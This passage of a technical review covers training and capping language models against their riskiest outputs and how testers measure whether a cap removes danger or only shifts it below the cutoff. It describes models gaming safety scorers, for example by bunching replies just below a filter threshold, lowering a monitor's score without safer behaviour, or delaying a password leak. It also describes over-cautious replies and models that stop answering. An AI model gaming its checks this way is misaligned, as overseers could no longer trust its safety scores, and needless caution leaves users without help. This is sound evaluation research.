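A cap also mostly changes unusual activations, which some harmless tasks depend on. Lu and colleagues found that models moved away from the assistant end when users asked for a particular literary voice, opened up about their feelings or talked about the nature of AI. The hacking direction also affects more than hacking. Meek and colleagues added this direction to the model's activations while the model wrote short stories in which a character would be worse off for answering a question honestly. In a story about a man returning a broken stereo, the share of versions in which he lied rose from 45% to 90% at the strongest setting. A novelist who wants a convincing liar or a rough, ironic narrator may need the activations that a cap removes, and a benchmark of mathematics or general knowledge would not detect the loss.

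## Experiments that train models against their riskiest outputs

Unlike a filter or an activation cap, training changes a model's parameters, so the model can adapt to the risk score and its ordinary replies can change too. The experiments so far measure the riskiest outputs well, but they provide only some evidence about typical behaviour and very little about whether outputs bunch just below the cutoff.

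### A price on average harm

The usual starting point is *Safe RLHF* (2023). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn a high reward. Safe RLHF uses two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harm. The second set trains a cost model, which scores how harmful a reply is. The language model then maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit d. It does this through the objective

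average reward − λ · (average cost − d)

where λ is the price of harm. The price changes during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, uses the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + a · λ_old · J

where a is a step size and J is a running average of the cost, measured relative to the limit. If λ is 1 and a is 0.1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and one 2 points below lowers it to 0.82. Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, fix the price in advance and charge it only above the limit.

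A limit on every reply would be stricter. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts by requiring every possible reply to have a cost below zero, but finds the resulting problem hard to solve with neural networks and limits expected cost instead.

Costs in this setup can be negative, which leaves extra room for a dangerous tail. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe replies can offset harmful ones. Suppose 95 replies have a cost of −2 each and 5 have a cost of 30 each, for an average of −0.4, and the limit on the average is −1. Training could meet the limit by cutting the cost of the five harmful replies from 30 to 18. It could also leave them unchanged and lower the other 95 from −2 to about −2.6, which would make ordinary replies more cautious without making the harmful ones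 any safer.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor, HC-RLHF, that requires high confidence that the model meets the limit. The limit still applies to the average, so greater confidence in meeting it doesn't help with the tail. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model writes.

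### Whether training uses up the allowance

Adjusting λ during training can push average cost up to the limit, d. While average cost is below d, λ keeps falling, which shrinks the penalty on high-cost replies. If those replies earn more reward, training makes them more likely until the average reaches d. At the best solution, either λ is zero and the limit makes no difference, or average cost equals d exactly. Individual replies can still have any cost, so the average can equal d without replies clustering near d.

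An agent whose average cost equals the limit will often exceed it on individual attempts. Suppose the cost of a robot's task is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 25. If the average cost is also 25, half of all attempts exceed the limit. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the limit to an extreme quantile instead. To keep 99% of attempts at or below 25, the robot's average would have to fall to 13.4. Some attempts could still reach the limit, but most would fall far below it.

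Few attempts in training are that extreme, so the method estimates the quantile with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It also gives extreme attempts extra weight in training. But a limit on a quantile is a VaR limit, so it doesn't restrict how far the remaining 1% of attempts can exceed it.

For language models, the evidence on whether training uses up the whole allowance under a limit is indirect. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with Safe RLHF and with a new method. The original model had an average cost of about 0, and each method had to improve the cost by about 10 points. In the paper's units, which differ from points by a constant factor, Safe RLHF lowered the average by 139 and an equally weighted version of the new method lowered it by 147. This gap is smaller than the variation between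 training runs. The similar results could mean that both models stopped at the limit, or that both had run out of easy improvements.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

The method that Chittepu and colleagues propose, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model with the original at every level of cost. Rank each model's replies from least to most costly. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any rank, its cost distribution is safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Full dominance is hard to optimise directly, so RAD requires

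average over ranks q of w(q) · max( Q_ref(q) − Q(q), 0 ) ≥ κ

where Q_ref(q) and Q(q) are the original and trained costs at rank q, w(q) is the weight on that rank and κ is the required improvement. Equal weights correspond to average cost, while weight on the highest ranks alone corresponds to CVaR.

This constraint is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the original model's costs at four equally weighted ranks are −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the trained model's are −60, 0, 10 and 30. The only improvement is 50 at the first rank, which averages to 12.5 across the four ranks and satisfies a requirement of 10, even though the worst reply's cost has risen from 20 to 30. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus any such deterioration, and say the deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of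 training.

The experiments tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using questions from the safety dataset BeaverTails. The cost model classified 55% of the original model's replies as safe, compared with 93% of replies after Safe RLHF. The table shows six of the seven weightings tested. Its last column gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini compared each model's replies with those of the Safe RLHF model.

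| Weight on the ranks | Judged safe by the cost model | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench: safer / tied / less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Near one chosen rank (VaR) | 88% | Lower | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| Highest ranks only (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | Lower | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | Similar | 30% / 49% / 21% |
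| Rising exponentially | 96% | Similar | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The paper describes the gain in safe replies as consistent, but the equal and VaR weightings were both below Safe RLHF's 93%. The CVaR weighting reduced unsafe replies from 7% to 3%. Its cost was lower in the tail but higher on average than the Safe RLHF model's. A limit on average cost may therefore have led Safe RLHF to lower the cost of replies that were already safe, while CVaR training concentrated on the dangerous ones.

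The CVaR model also lost some helpfulness. The power and exponential weightings look like better compromises, with 96% of replies judged safe and about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. They also have the most convincing results on HarmBench, where the judge was not used in training. However, the reward model that measured helpfulness was also used to train the models, and all results come from three training runs.

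### Training on the worst replies to each prompt

Other methods maximise CVaR directly. Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the average reward with the average over the worst fraction α of replies to each prompt. Liu and colleagues compute it as

CVaR = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · average of max( η − G, 0 ) ]

where G is a reply's reward after the KL penalty and η is a threshold. Take ten replies with values of G from 1 to 10, and let α be 0.2. With η at 2, only the worst reply falls short, by 1, so the average shortfall is 0.1. The formula gives 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, the average of the two worst replies.

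The threshold here resembles a cutoff, but it rises as the worst replies improve. A reply that ends up just above the old threshold may soon be among the worst again, so the objective creates little incentive to leave it there. However, the objective weights all prompts equally. The worst tenth of replies to a question about recipes counts as much as the worst tenth of replies to a question about weapons, so training also affects replies to harmless requests.

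Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. They trained the model at values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 and tested it at the values in between. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and others used models with up to 8 billion.

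The table shows two of the tasks. The safety score is the harm score with its sign reversed, so higher is safer. The average over the worst 80% of replies is close to the average over all of them.

| Training | Safety score, worst 20% | Safety score, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.460 | 0.400 |
| Worst 90% of replies | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
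| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.174 | 0.083 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.105 | 0.086 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.105 | 0.083 |

Models trained on the worst 50% and the worst 10% had almost the same safety score across most replies, but their worst replies scored 5.75 and 8.48 respectively. An operator who looked only at the average would miss nearly all of that difference. In these two tasks, focusing training on the worst replies did not visibly lower the broader average. A third task, completing film reviews in a positive tone, suggested a trade-off. Compared with training on the worst 90%, training on the worst 10% raised the score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. Scores on this task varied so much between runs that this drop could easily be due to chance.

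The models that supplied these scores had also guided training, so Liu and colleagues checked the results by using a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate safety. On the safety task, it never rated the original model safer than the adjustable one, so the improvement was not limited to the training score. But neither scorer measured helpfulness, so a model could do well on the safety task by giving empty answers, as long as the KL penalty allowed it.

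### Finding failures too rare to sample

A failure can become so rare that training no longer encounters it. Ordinary reinforcement learning draws replies from the current model and directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when one turns up. If a training run draws 20,000 replies, a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing at all. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to look for such failures. Their method, RePULSe, aims to draw replies from

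σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( −β · r(y) )

where p(y) is the main model's probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward and β sets the preference for low rewards. This is the formula for the best model under a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours bad replies that the main model could still plausibly produce. The main model then trains for high average reward and, at the same time, for a low probability of the replies that the second model finds.

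In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2, an early, compact language model, continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact total probability of swear words and similar terms. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, but then little further. RePULSe continued to reduce it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

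They also tested two chat models, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with replies of up to 20 and 100 tokens. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 on a scale from about −7 to 7, or below −7 on a scale from about −10 to 10. On new prompts, RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average performance and the probability of bad replies than standard training. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared only when the probability of bad replies was low. Average performance was reward minus the KL penalty, so it partly reflected how far training had moved the model.

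The number of replies with a reward below −5 would fall even if bad replies only moved to −4.9. Zhao and colleagues partly rule this out, because they reached similar conclusions using the average reward of the worst replies, which would barely change after such small moves. Their training target also had no cutoff. In limited tests, a version that targeted only replies below a fixed reward did worse, perhaps because it learns nothing when no sampled reply falls below that reward. However, the same reward model guided training and identified bad replies, so both measures would miss bad replies that it scored too highly.

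RePULSe uses about half its samples to search for failures, so the main model gets half as many updates for the same total number of samples. RePULSe worked well when training had nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties and slower convergence, standard training with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe. The model that searches for failures is also a hazard, since it learns to produce the outputs the main model should avoid.

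### Training for a predictable worst case

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) try to make a model's worst failures easier to forecast. They start from a method by Jones and colleagues that extends a line through the highest risk scores in a small test to predict the highest score in a much larger deployment. The forecast goes wrong if the highest scores don't follow the line. Schwarzer and Niekum's training repeatedly divides a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measures the forecast's error, and changes the model to reduce that error.

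A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a forbidden output rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this in two ways. Their main method accepts only changes to a score that would lower it. The alternative, an anchor constraint, uses each prompt's original score as a ceiling. A score that training has lowered can rise back to the ceiling without penalty, but if it goes higher, the penalty is the square of the excess.

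The anchor constraint is the closest thing in these experiments to a threshold cap, with a separate cutoff for each prompt. Unlike an ordinary cap, it gives the riskiest prompt the highest cutoff, so the constraint itself doesn't require that prompt to become safer. Schwarzer and Niekum combine it with a spread constraint, which stops the model from improving the forecast simply by moving all the high scores closer together.

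The experiments tested the constraints on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In one task, the model had a secret password and each prompt tried to extract it. The other task used real user prompts from the WildChat collection that were marked as toxic. The risk was the probability that the reply began with the password in the first task and with an offensive word in the second. The table gives results for passwords and groups of toxic prompts not used in training. Falls in risk are in nats (natural-log units), so a fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

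| Prompts and protection | Forecast error divided by | Fall for the riskiest prompt | Fall for the median prompt | KL divergence on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password, main method | 185 | 102.5 | 68.3 | 0.0057 |
| Password, anchor only | 1,091 | 101.5 | 67.0 | 0.0096 |
| Password, anchor and spread | 4.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 | 0.00046 |
| Toxic, main method | 6.4 | 105.6 | 90.2 | 22 |
| Toxic, anchor only | 5.6 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 0.015 |
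| Toxic, anchor and spread | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 0.00004 |

With both constraints, the highest probability of an offensive opening fell by a factor of about 50 and the median by a factor of about 9, so training changed the worst prompt more than the typical one. On the password prompts, the typical prompt changed far more than the worst one, with the highest probability falling by a factor of about 400 and the median by a factor of about 1.6 million.

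The forecast error never used the median prompt. Even in the most uneven division of the password prompts, it could use no score below the 433rd highest of 935, which is still above the median. The fall at the median must therefore have come mostly through the parameters that all prompts share. The theory of an ideal cap does not account for this effect. Neither constraint prevents such a fall, because the anchor penalises increases in risk and the spread constraint applies only to the high scores.

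In one group of 2,300 toxic prompts, chosen because the original forecast had been poor, the highest probability in the deployment set fell from 3.2% to 0.043%. The score at every rank in that set also fell, so risk had not built up at some level below the old maximum. The risk from individual prompts could still rise, because the anchor applied only to the training prompts. Every group of toxic prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum held back contained at least one prompt whose risk had risen, by a factor of about 10 in the worst case.

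### What happened to ordinary replies

The median prompt in these tests was still an attempt to extract a password or a prompt marked as toxic, so it does not represent everyday use. A lower risk on that prompt does no harm by itself. Ordinary prompts are a better guide to typical behaviour. With both constraints, the models answered at least 15 of 16 ordinary prompts normally in each training run for the password task, and 79 of 80 across all runs for the toxic task.

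The tiny KL divergences in the table understate how much the models differed. Schwarzer and Niekum measured them at the first token the model generates, which almost always opens a section of private reasoning. At the first token of the reply itself, with reasoning switched off, the divergences were 0.025 for the password task and 0.052 for the toxic one. The second is about the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 66% of the time. Training with both constraints therefore changed how ordinary replies began, but it rarely stopped the model from answering.

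In a separate password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum compared their main method with a cruder one that lowered every prompt's risk score. Both reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, but the cruder method did much more damage to the model's ordinary answers. The original model answered 15 of 16 ordinary prompts normally. Models trained with the main method answered 14 to 16, while those trained with the cruder method answered 0 to 9, mostly because they stopped after their private reasoning without giving a reply. The comparison is imperfect because the cruder method made 8,000 small updates and the main method made 200.

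In the first experiments on toxic prompts, replies collapsed under both methods. The KL penalty applied to the token that opens the private reasoning, while the risk score came from the first token of the reply. Because a KL penalty preserves typical behaviour only where it is applied, training could change the reply drastically with almost no penalty. When Schwarzer and Niekum moved the penalty to the first token of the reply and used the two constraints, the models answered normally again.

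### Leaks later in the reply

A model scored only on its first token could also substitute a harmless opening word and reveal the password afterwards. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum generated 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a model with 4 billion parameters and searched them for the password. The original leaked it in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither the version trained for predictable risk nor the version trained simply to lower its risk scores leaked it in any reply.

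This is good evidence that training prevented leaks rather than just delaying them, because the test could detect late leaks and found many in the original model. But a search for the exact password would miss one that the model spelled out letter by letter or translated. The check also used the main method, so it doesn't show whether training the smaller models with both constraints moved any leaks to later in the reply. In general, training against a monitor can lower the monitor's score without improving the model's behavior.

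### Grading severity instead of drawing a line

All these methods depend on how they score a partly dangerous reply. OpenAI's earlier safety training taught the model either to answer fully or to refuse, based on the user's request. The safe-completions method of August 2025 scores the reply instead and, as Yuan and colleagues explain, penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity.

Suppose a user asks a question with both legitimate and harmful uses. A detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.6, while a more general answer has a helpfulness of 0.7 and a safety of 1. If training gave full credit for helpfulness to any answer with a safety of at least 0.5, the detailed answer would score 1 and the general answer 0.7. The model would do best by making its answers as detailed as the cutoff allows, so their safety scores would bunch at or just above 0.5. Safe-completions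 training multiplies helpfulness by safety, so the general answer scores 0.7 and the detailed answer 0.6. A refusal that points the user towards a safe alternative can also earn credit, because the reward includes indirect help.

Grading can also make the remaining mistakes less severe. A model that can only answer fully or refuse gives full details whenever it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, whereas a model with intermediate options may still give only a general answer. This fits OpenAI's controlled comparison, in which the remaining failures were less severe. Yuan and colleagues also report less severe failures and substantially more helpful replies from GPT-5 than from its predecessor o3, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

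## How to measure whether a cap removed danger or moved it

Counting the outputs above the cutoff cannot show whether a cap removed danger or moved it. A tester also needs to examine the outputs just below the cutoff, the outputs a different scorer rates worst, and ordinary outputs. Economists have methods for studying the area around a cutoff, and statisticians have methods for studying rare events. Both work better on language models than on borrowers, because a tester can rerun the same prompts with the cap off.

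### Estimating a pile-up without a comparison run

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can only buy mortgages up to a maximum size, the conforming loan limit. Larger loans carry higher interest rates, so someone who needs slightly more than the limit has a reason to borrow exactly the limit. In *The Interest Rate Elasticity of Mortgage Demand* (2017), Anthony DeFusco and Andrew Paciorek used the cluster of loans at the limit to estimate how much less people borrow when rates rise.

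The researcher sorts loans into narrow bins by size and counts the loans in each. The next step is to leave out the bins around the limit, fit a smooth curve to the others, and extend the curve across the part left out. The curve is an estimate of the counterfactual distribution, and it gives two quantities:

excess = observed − predicted, summed over the bins just inside the limit

gap = predicted − observed, summed over the bins just beyond it

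If every loan missing from the gap moved to the limit, the gap and the excess are equal. Researchers often adjust the range they leave out until the two match, as in the study of England's four-hour target. Assuming they match is a poor choice for a safety cap, which is meant to make some cases disappear. If cases disappear, the gap is larger than the excess, and the difference is the number of cases that did not end up just inside the limit.

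Some of those cases may have gone somewhere else, and the ones piled up at the cutoff may be no safer. DeFusco and Paciorek found that about a third of the response came from borrowers who kept their first mortgage at the limit and took out a second for the rest, so they owed as much in total as before. A study of first mortgages alone would have missed the second loans.

The estimated excess just below a cutoff can depend heavily on the curve used to predict the count there. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks every reply scoring above 0.8, and the operator keeps only the replies that users received. From 0.45 to 0.75, in steps of 0.05, the bins contain 1,000, 800, 640, 512, 410 and 328 replies. The bin from 0.75 to 0.80 contains 400. The first six counts fall by about 20% per bin, and a curve that continues this pattern predicts 262 replies in the last bin, for an excess of 138. A straight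 line fitted to the same six counts predicts 149, for an excess of 251, and a quadratic curve predicts 286, for an excess of 114. The operator can't check which curve is right against the replies above the cutoff, because none were kept.

### What the size of a pile-up cannot show

Economists first used bunching to study income tax. Many countries tax income above certain thresholds at a higher rate, and incomes tend to pile up at those thresholds. The size of the pile seemed to reveal how strongly people respond to tax. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that it does not, unless the researcher makes assumptions about what incomes would otherwise have been. In simplified form, the relation is

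share who bunch = ∫ f(y) dy, from K to K + Δ

where K is the threshold, Δ is the furthest that anyone moves to reach it, and f is the density of incomes without the threshold. The data give the share on the left. But Δ and f are both unknown, and there is only one equation. If 2% of people bunch, and 1% would otherwise have had incomes in each $1,000 above the threshold, people moved by up to $2,000. If only 0.25% would have been in each $1,000, they moved by up to $8,000.

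Blomquist and colleagues illustrate this with three distributions of people's preferences that produce the same observed incomes, even though the response to tax is four times as strong in one as in another. Earlier methods got a single answer by assuming a shape for the hidden part of the distribution, such as a straight line or a polynomial. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) also concludes that the common methods either implicitly restrict the hidden distribution or fail to find the true response.

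Bunching is still good evidence that people respond in some way. *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) adds the condition that the distribution would have been smooth without the threshold. Incomes probably meet this condition, but risk scores may not. A classifier might give a score of about 0.78 to nearly every reply that mentions a drug and a dose, which would create a hump below 0.8 even without a cap. The same paper suggests addressing this by comparing the data with a reference distribution from a time or place where the threshold does not apply.

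### Testing for a jump at the cutoff

Density tests check only whether cases suddenly become more or less common at the cutoff. McCrary proposed the first widely used version in 2008. It sorts the data into bins, smooths the counts separately on each side of the cutoff, and compares the two curves at the cutoff. The analyst has to choose the width of the bins and the range of data to smooth.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, avoid the bins. For every value x, they calculate the share of cases at or below x. This share climbs steeply where cases are common and slowly where they are rare, so its slope is the density. They fit a curve to it on each side of the cutoff and use the slopes at the cutoff in

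T = (density just above − density just below) / standard error

If there is no jump, T rarely lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96. One trial of the test used data from Head Start, a US programme for poor children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start funds, choosing them by a poverty index based on the 1960 census. The recommended version of the test gave a p-value of 0.25, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. This is expected, because no county could have changed its answers to a census taken five years earlier. The test used 762 counties on one side of the cutoff and 210 on the other, whereas McCrary's version had only 24 bins on each side and so would have been more likely to miss a real jump.

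The result can still depend on how the analyst weights the observations near the cutoff. *Kernel Choice Matters for Local Polynomial Density Estimators at Boundaries* (2023) reanalysed data from a university that placed students on academic probation if their grades fell below a cutoff. The usual weighting gave a p-value of 0.082 and another gave 0.020, so by the customary standard of 0.05, only the second showed a jump at the cutoff.

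The test is useless for replies that have passed a filter. None of them score above the cutoff, so there is always a jump there, whether the cap removed danger or moved it. The test makes more sense for drafts from before the filter, or for a cap that only penalises high scores and leaves some outputs above the cutoff. Even then, a jump may arise only because cases above the cutoff disappeared, as loans on the risky side of the 620 credit score did.

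### Switching the cap off

An AI developer can avoid most of these difficulties by observing the counterfactual distribution directly. The method depends on where the cap acts. For a filter, the developer only needs to keep every draft and its score. For an activation cap, the developer has to sample many replies to each prompt with the cap on and with it off, then compare the two sets. A cap in training requires a second model, trained with the same data, rewards and number of steps but without the cap, because the model from before training is the wrong baseline.

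Random variation can hide a small pile below the cutoff. In the chatbot example, 30 replies in 10,000 score between 0.7 and 0.8 without the cap. If the cap moves 5 more into that range, separate runs of 10,000 prompts without and with the cap would give about 30 and 35. The difference has a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be chance. With 200,000 prompts in each run, the counts would be about 600 and 700 with a standard error of about 36, which is reasonably clear evidence. Running the system twice with the cap off also helps, because the difference between those runs shows how much the counts vary when nothing has changed.

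Once the tester knows the size of the pile, a held-out scorer can show what is in it. Suppose the 30 original replies have an average harm of 0.5 according to that scorer, and that the capped system produces 50 replies in the same range with an average of 0.62. If the original 30 are unchanged, the extra 20 have an average of

(50 × 0.62 − 30 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.8

If the held-out scorer also gave an average of 0.8 to the 20 replies that used to exceed the cutoff, the cap changed their wording but not their danger. An average of 0.46 across the 50 replies would mean those 20 averaged 0.4, half as harmful as before.

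A scorer needs a fine enough scale to show whether replies cluster just below the cutoff. The judge that comes with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests for testing models, can only return 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and researchers commonly count 0.75 and above as harmful. A reply barely short of harmful then gets the same 0.5 as one well short of it. The judge can still detect a large move from 0.75 to 0.5.

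Running the same prompts twice also leaves out the rewordings that users try after a refusal. To include them, the tester needs people, or a program that simulates a user, to continue each conversation under each condition.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a capped model gives a harmful reply with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n. A tester who sees no harmful replies in 1,000 trials can therefore only claim a rate below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no harmful replies.

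The trials have to resemble actual use and be independent. Thirty thousand replies to the same 300 prompts are weak evidence about other prompts. If the judge recognises only 70% of harmful replies, the tester needs about 43,000 trials to support the same claim. If it also flags one harmless reply in 1,000, those trials will produce about 43 false alarms that someone will have to read.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a small test can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. They first took one reply to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random replies to each.

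| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so 74% does not mean that most replies were harmful. This makes the column very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. The low figures for Olmo and Phi-4 suggest that the judge is usually more accurate than that, at least on their replies, and the paper reproduces a Llama reply that starts to explain how to make a fake identity document. Angell and colleagues accept that fallible judges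 are a source of error. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it seems clear that testing only one reply per request greatly understates what these models can produce.

A test with one reply per prompt may find no failures with the cap on and almost none with it off, in which case it cannot show whether the cap had any effect.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They assign each prompt the probability that a reply to it shows the bad behaviour. If a prompt fails once in a million replies, a single reply is very unlikely to reveal the failure, but the probability still distinguishes that prompt from safer ones.

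Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n,

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d · log n

where c and d are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate c and d from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and then extend the line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have probabilities above one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above one in 10,000. The value of −log Q has then fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, as n rose tenfold. If it falls by a third again, one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 0.2%. After another such step, one prompt in 100,000 has a probability above 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts can in this way give warning of a prompt that a company would only meet after launch.

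The main experiments used prompts that another model had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did so in 72%.

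These results have important limits. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword also gave fairly accurate forecasts, though. The deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Forecasts of this kind did badly on some groups of toxic prompts in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments.

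A cap makes the last two problems worse. Attackers have more reason to change their prompts when a filter blocks them, and the remaining failures come from prompts whose harmful replies score too low. A test of 1,000 prompts may contain no such prompts. A tester should therefore make separate forecasts with the cap on and off, and check each against a larger sample before relying on the difference.

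### Sampling harmful replies more often

Angell and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to measure the failure probability of a single prompt without drawing tens of thousands of replies. They use importance sampling. The tester draws replies from a second model that gives harmful replies much more often, and then reduces the weight of each reply to correct for this:

estimated probability = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

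Here k is the number of replies, h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model under test would write it, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the second model would. Suppose 1 in 10,000 replies from the model under test is harmful, compared with 1 in 10 from the second model, and each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely under the second model. Of 500 replies from the second model, about 50 are harmful, and each has a weight p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the model under test would most likely contain no harmful ones.

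The method is correct on average only if the second model can produce every reply that the model under test can. In the terms used earlier, KL(p‖q) has to be finite. It also works poorly if the two models are too different, because a few replies with very large weights then dominate the estimate. On the benchmarks that Angell and colleagues used, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the results of ordinary sampling. They could check this only on requests where 10,000 ordinary draws had found at least one harmful reply, so they had nothing to compare the estimates with for rarer failures. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger reduction with another method on one small model.

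Importance sampling is especially well suited to studying filters. If the tester counts only harmful replies whose risk score is at or below the cutoff, the formula estimates how often harm gets past the filter. The tester can reuse the same replies for any number of cutoffs, because changing the cutoff only changes which replies count. The tester must use the held-out scorer to identify harmful replies. The tester also needs the probabilities p and q, which in practice limits the method to people with access to the model's internals.

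Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to get around the safety training. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. Ordinary sampling can check the 28% estimate but not the much smaller one, and in general the paraphrases with higher estimates did produce harmful replies after fewer samples. A cap that works on a request's original wording may therefore be much less effective when the request is reworded, so a test set should contain several versions of each request.

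### Measuring ordinary replies

KL divergence is the most general measure of how far a cap has changed a model. To estimate it, the tester draws replies from the capped model and averages log(π_cap(y)/π(y)), where π is the model without the cap. Under a hard cap, the divergence is infinite in the reverse order, with the uncapped model first.

The average KL divergence is hard to interpret on its own. An ideal cap that removes 0.2% of replies to every prompt has a divergence of 0.002. A cap that leaves 999 prompts in 1,000 unchanged and has a divergence of 2 on the remaining one has the same average. If that prompt comes from a chemistry student, the second cap has made the model much worse for chemistry students, and the average does not show it. KL divergence also treats all changes in wording alike, so a model that comes to prefer one polite closing phrase over another can show a sizeable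 divergence without becoming more or less useful.

Comparing quantiles shows where in the distribution the scores have changed. The tester ranks the replies by score, separately with the cap on and off, and subtracts one score from the other at each rank. In the chatbot example, if the cap affects only the tail, the differences are close to zero up to about the 99.8th percentile. If the model has become more cautious in general, there are differences in the middle as well. This method misses changes that cancel out. If one reply's score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's goes from 0.2 to 0.1, every quantile stays the same. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt reveals such changes. Comparing helpfulness in the same way is also useful, since risk scores do not measure vagueness.

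Unlike the other two methods, capability tests measure whether the model can still do particular tasks. But they cover only the tasks somebody thought to include, as Raj's results on mathematics showed, and most are too small to rule out a modest loss. If a model answers about 75% of 500 questions correctly, chance alone can produce a difference of 5 percentage points between two runs. Reducing this to 1 point takes about 14,000 questions, or fewer if the tester compares the two runs question by question.

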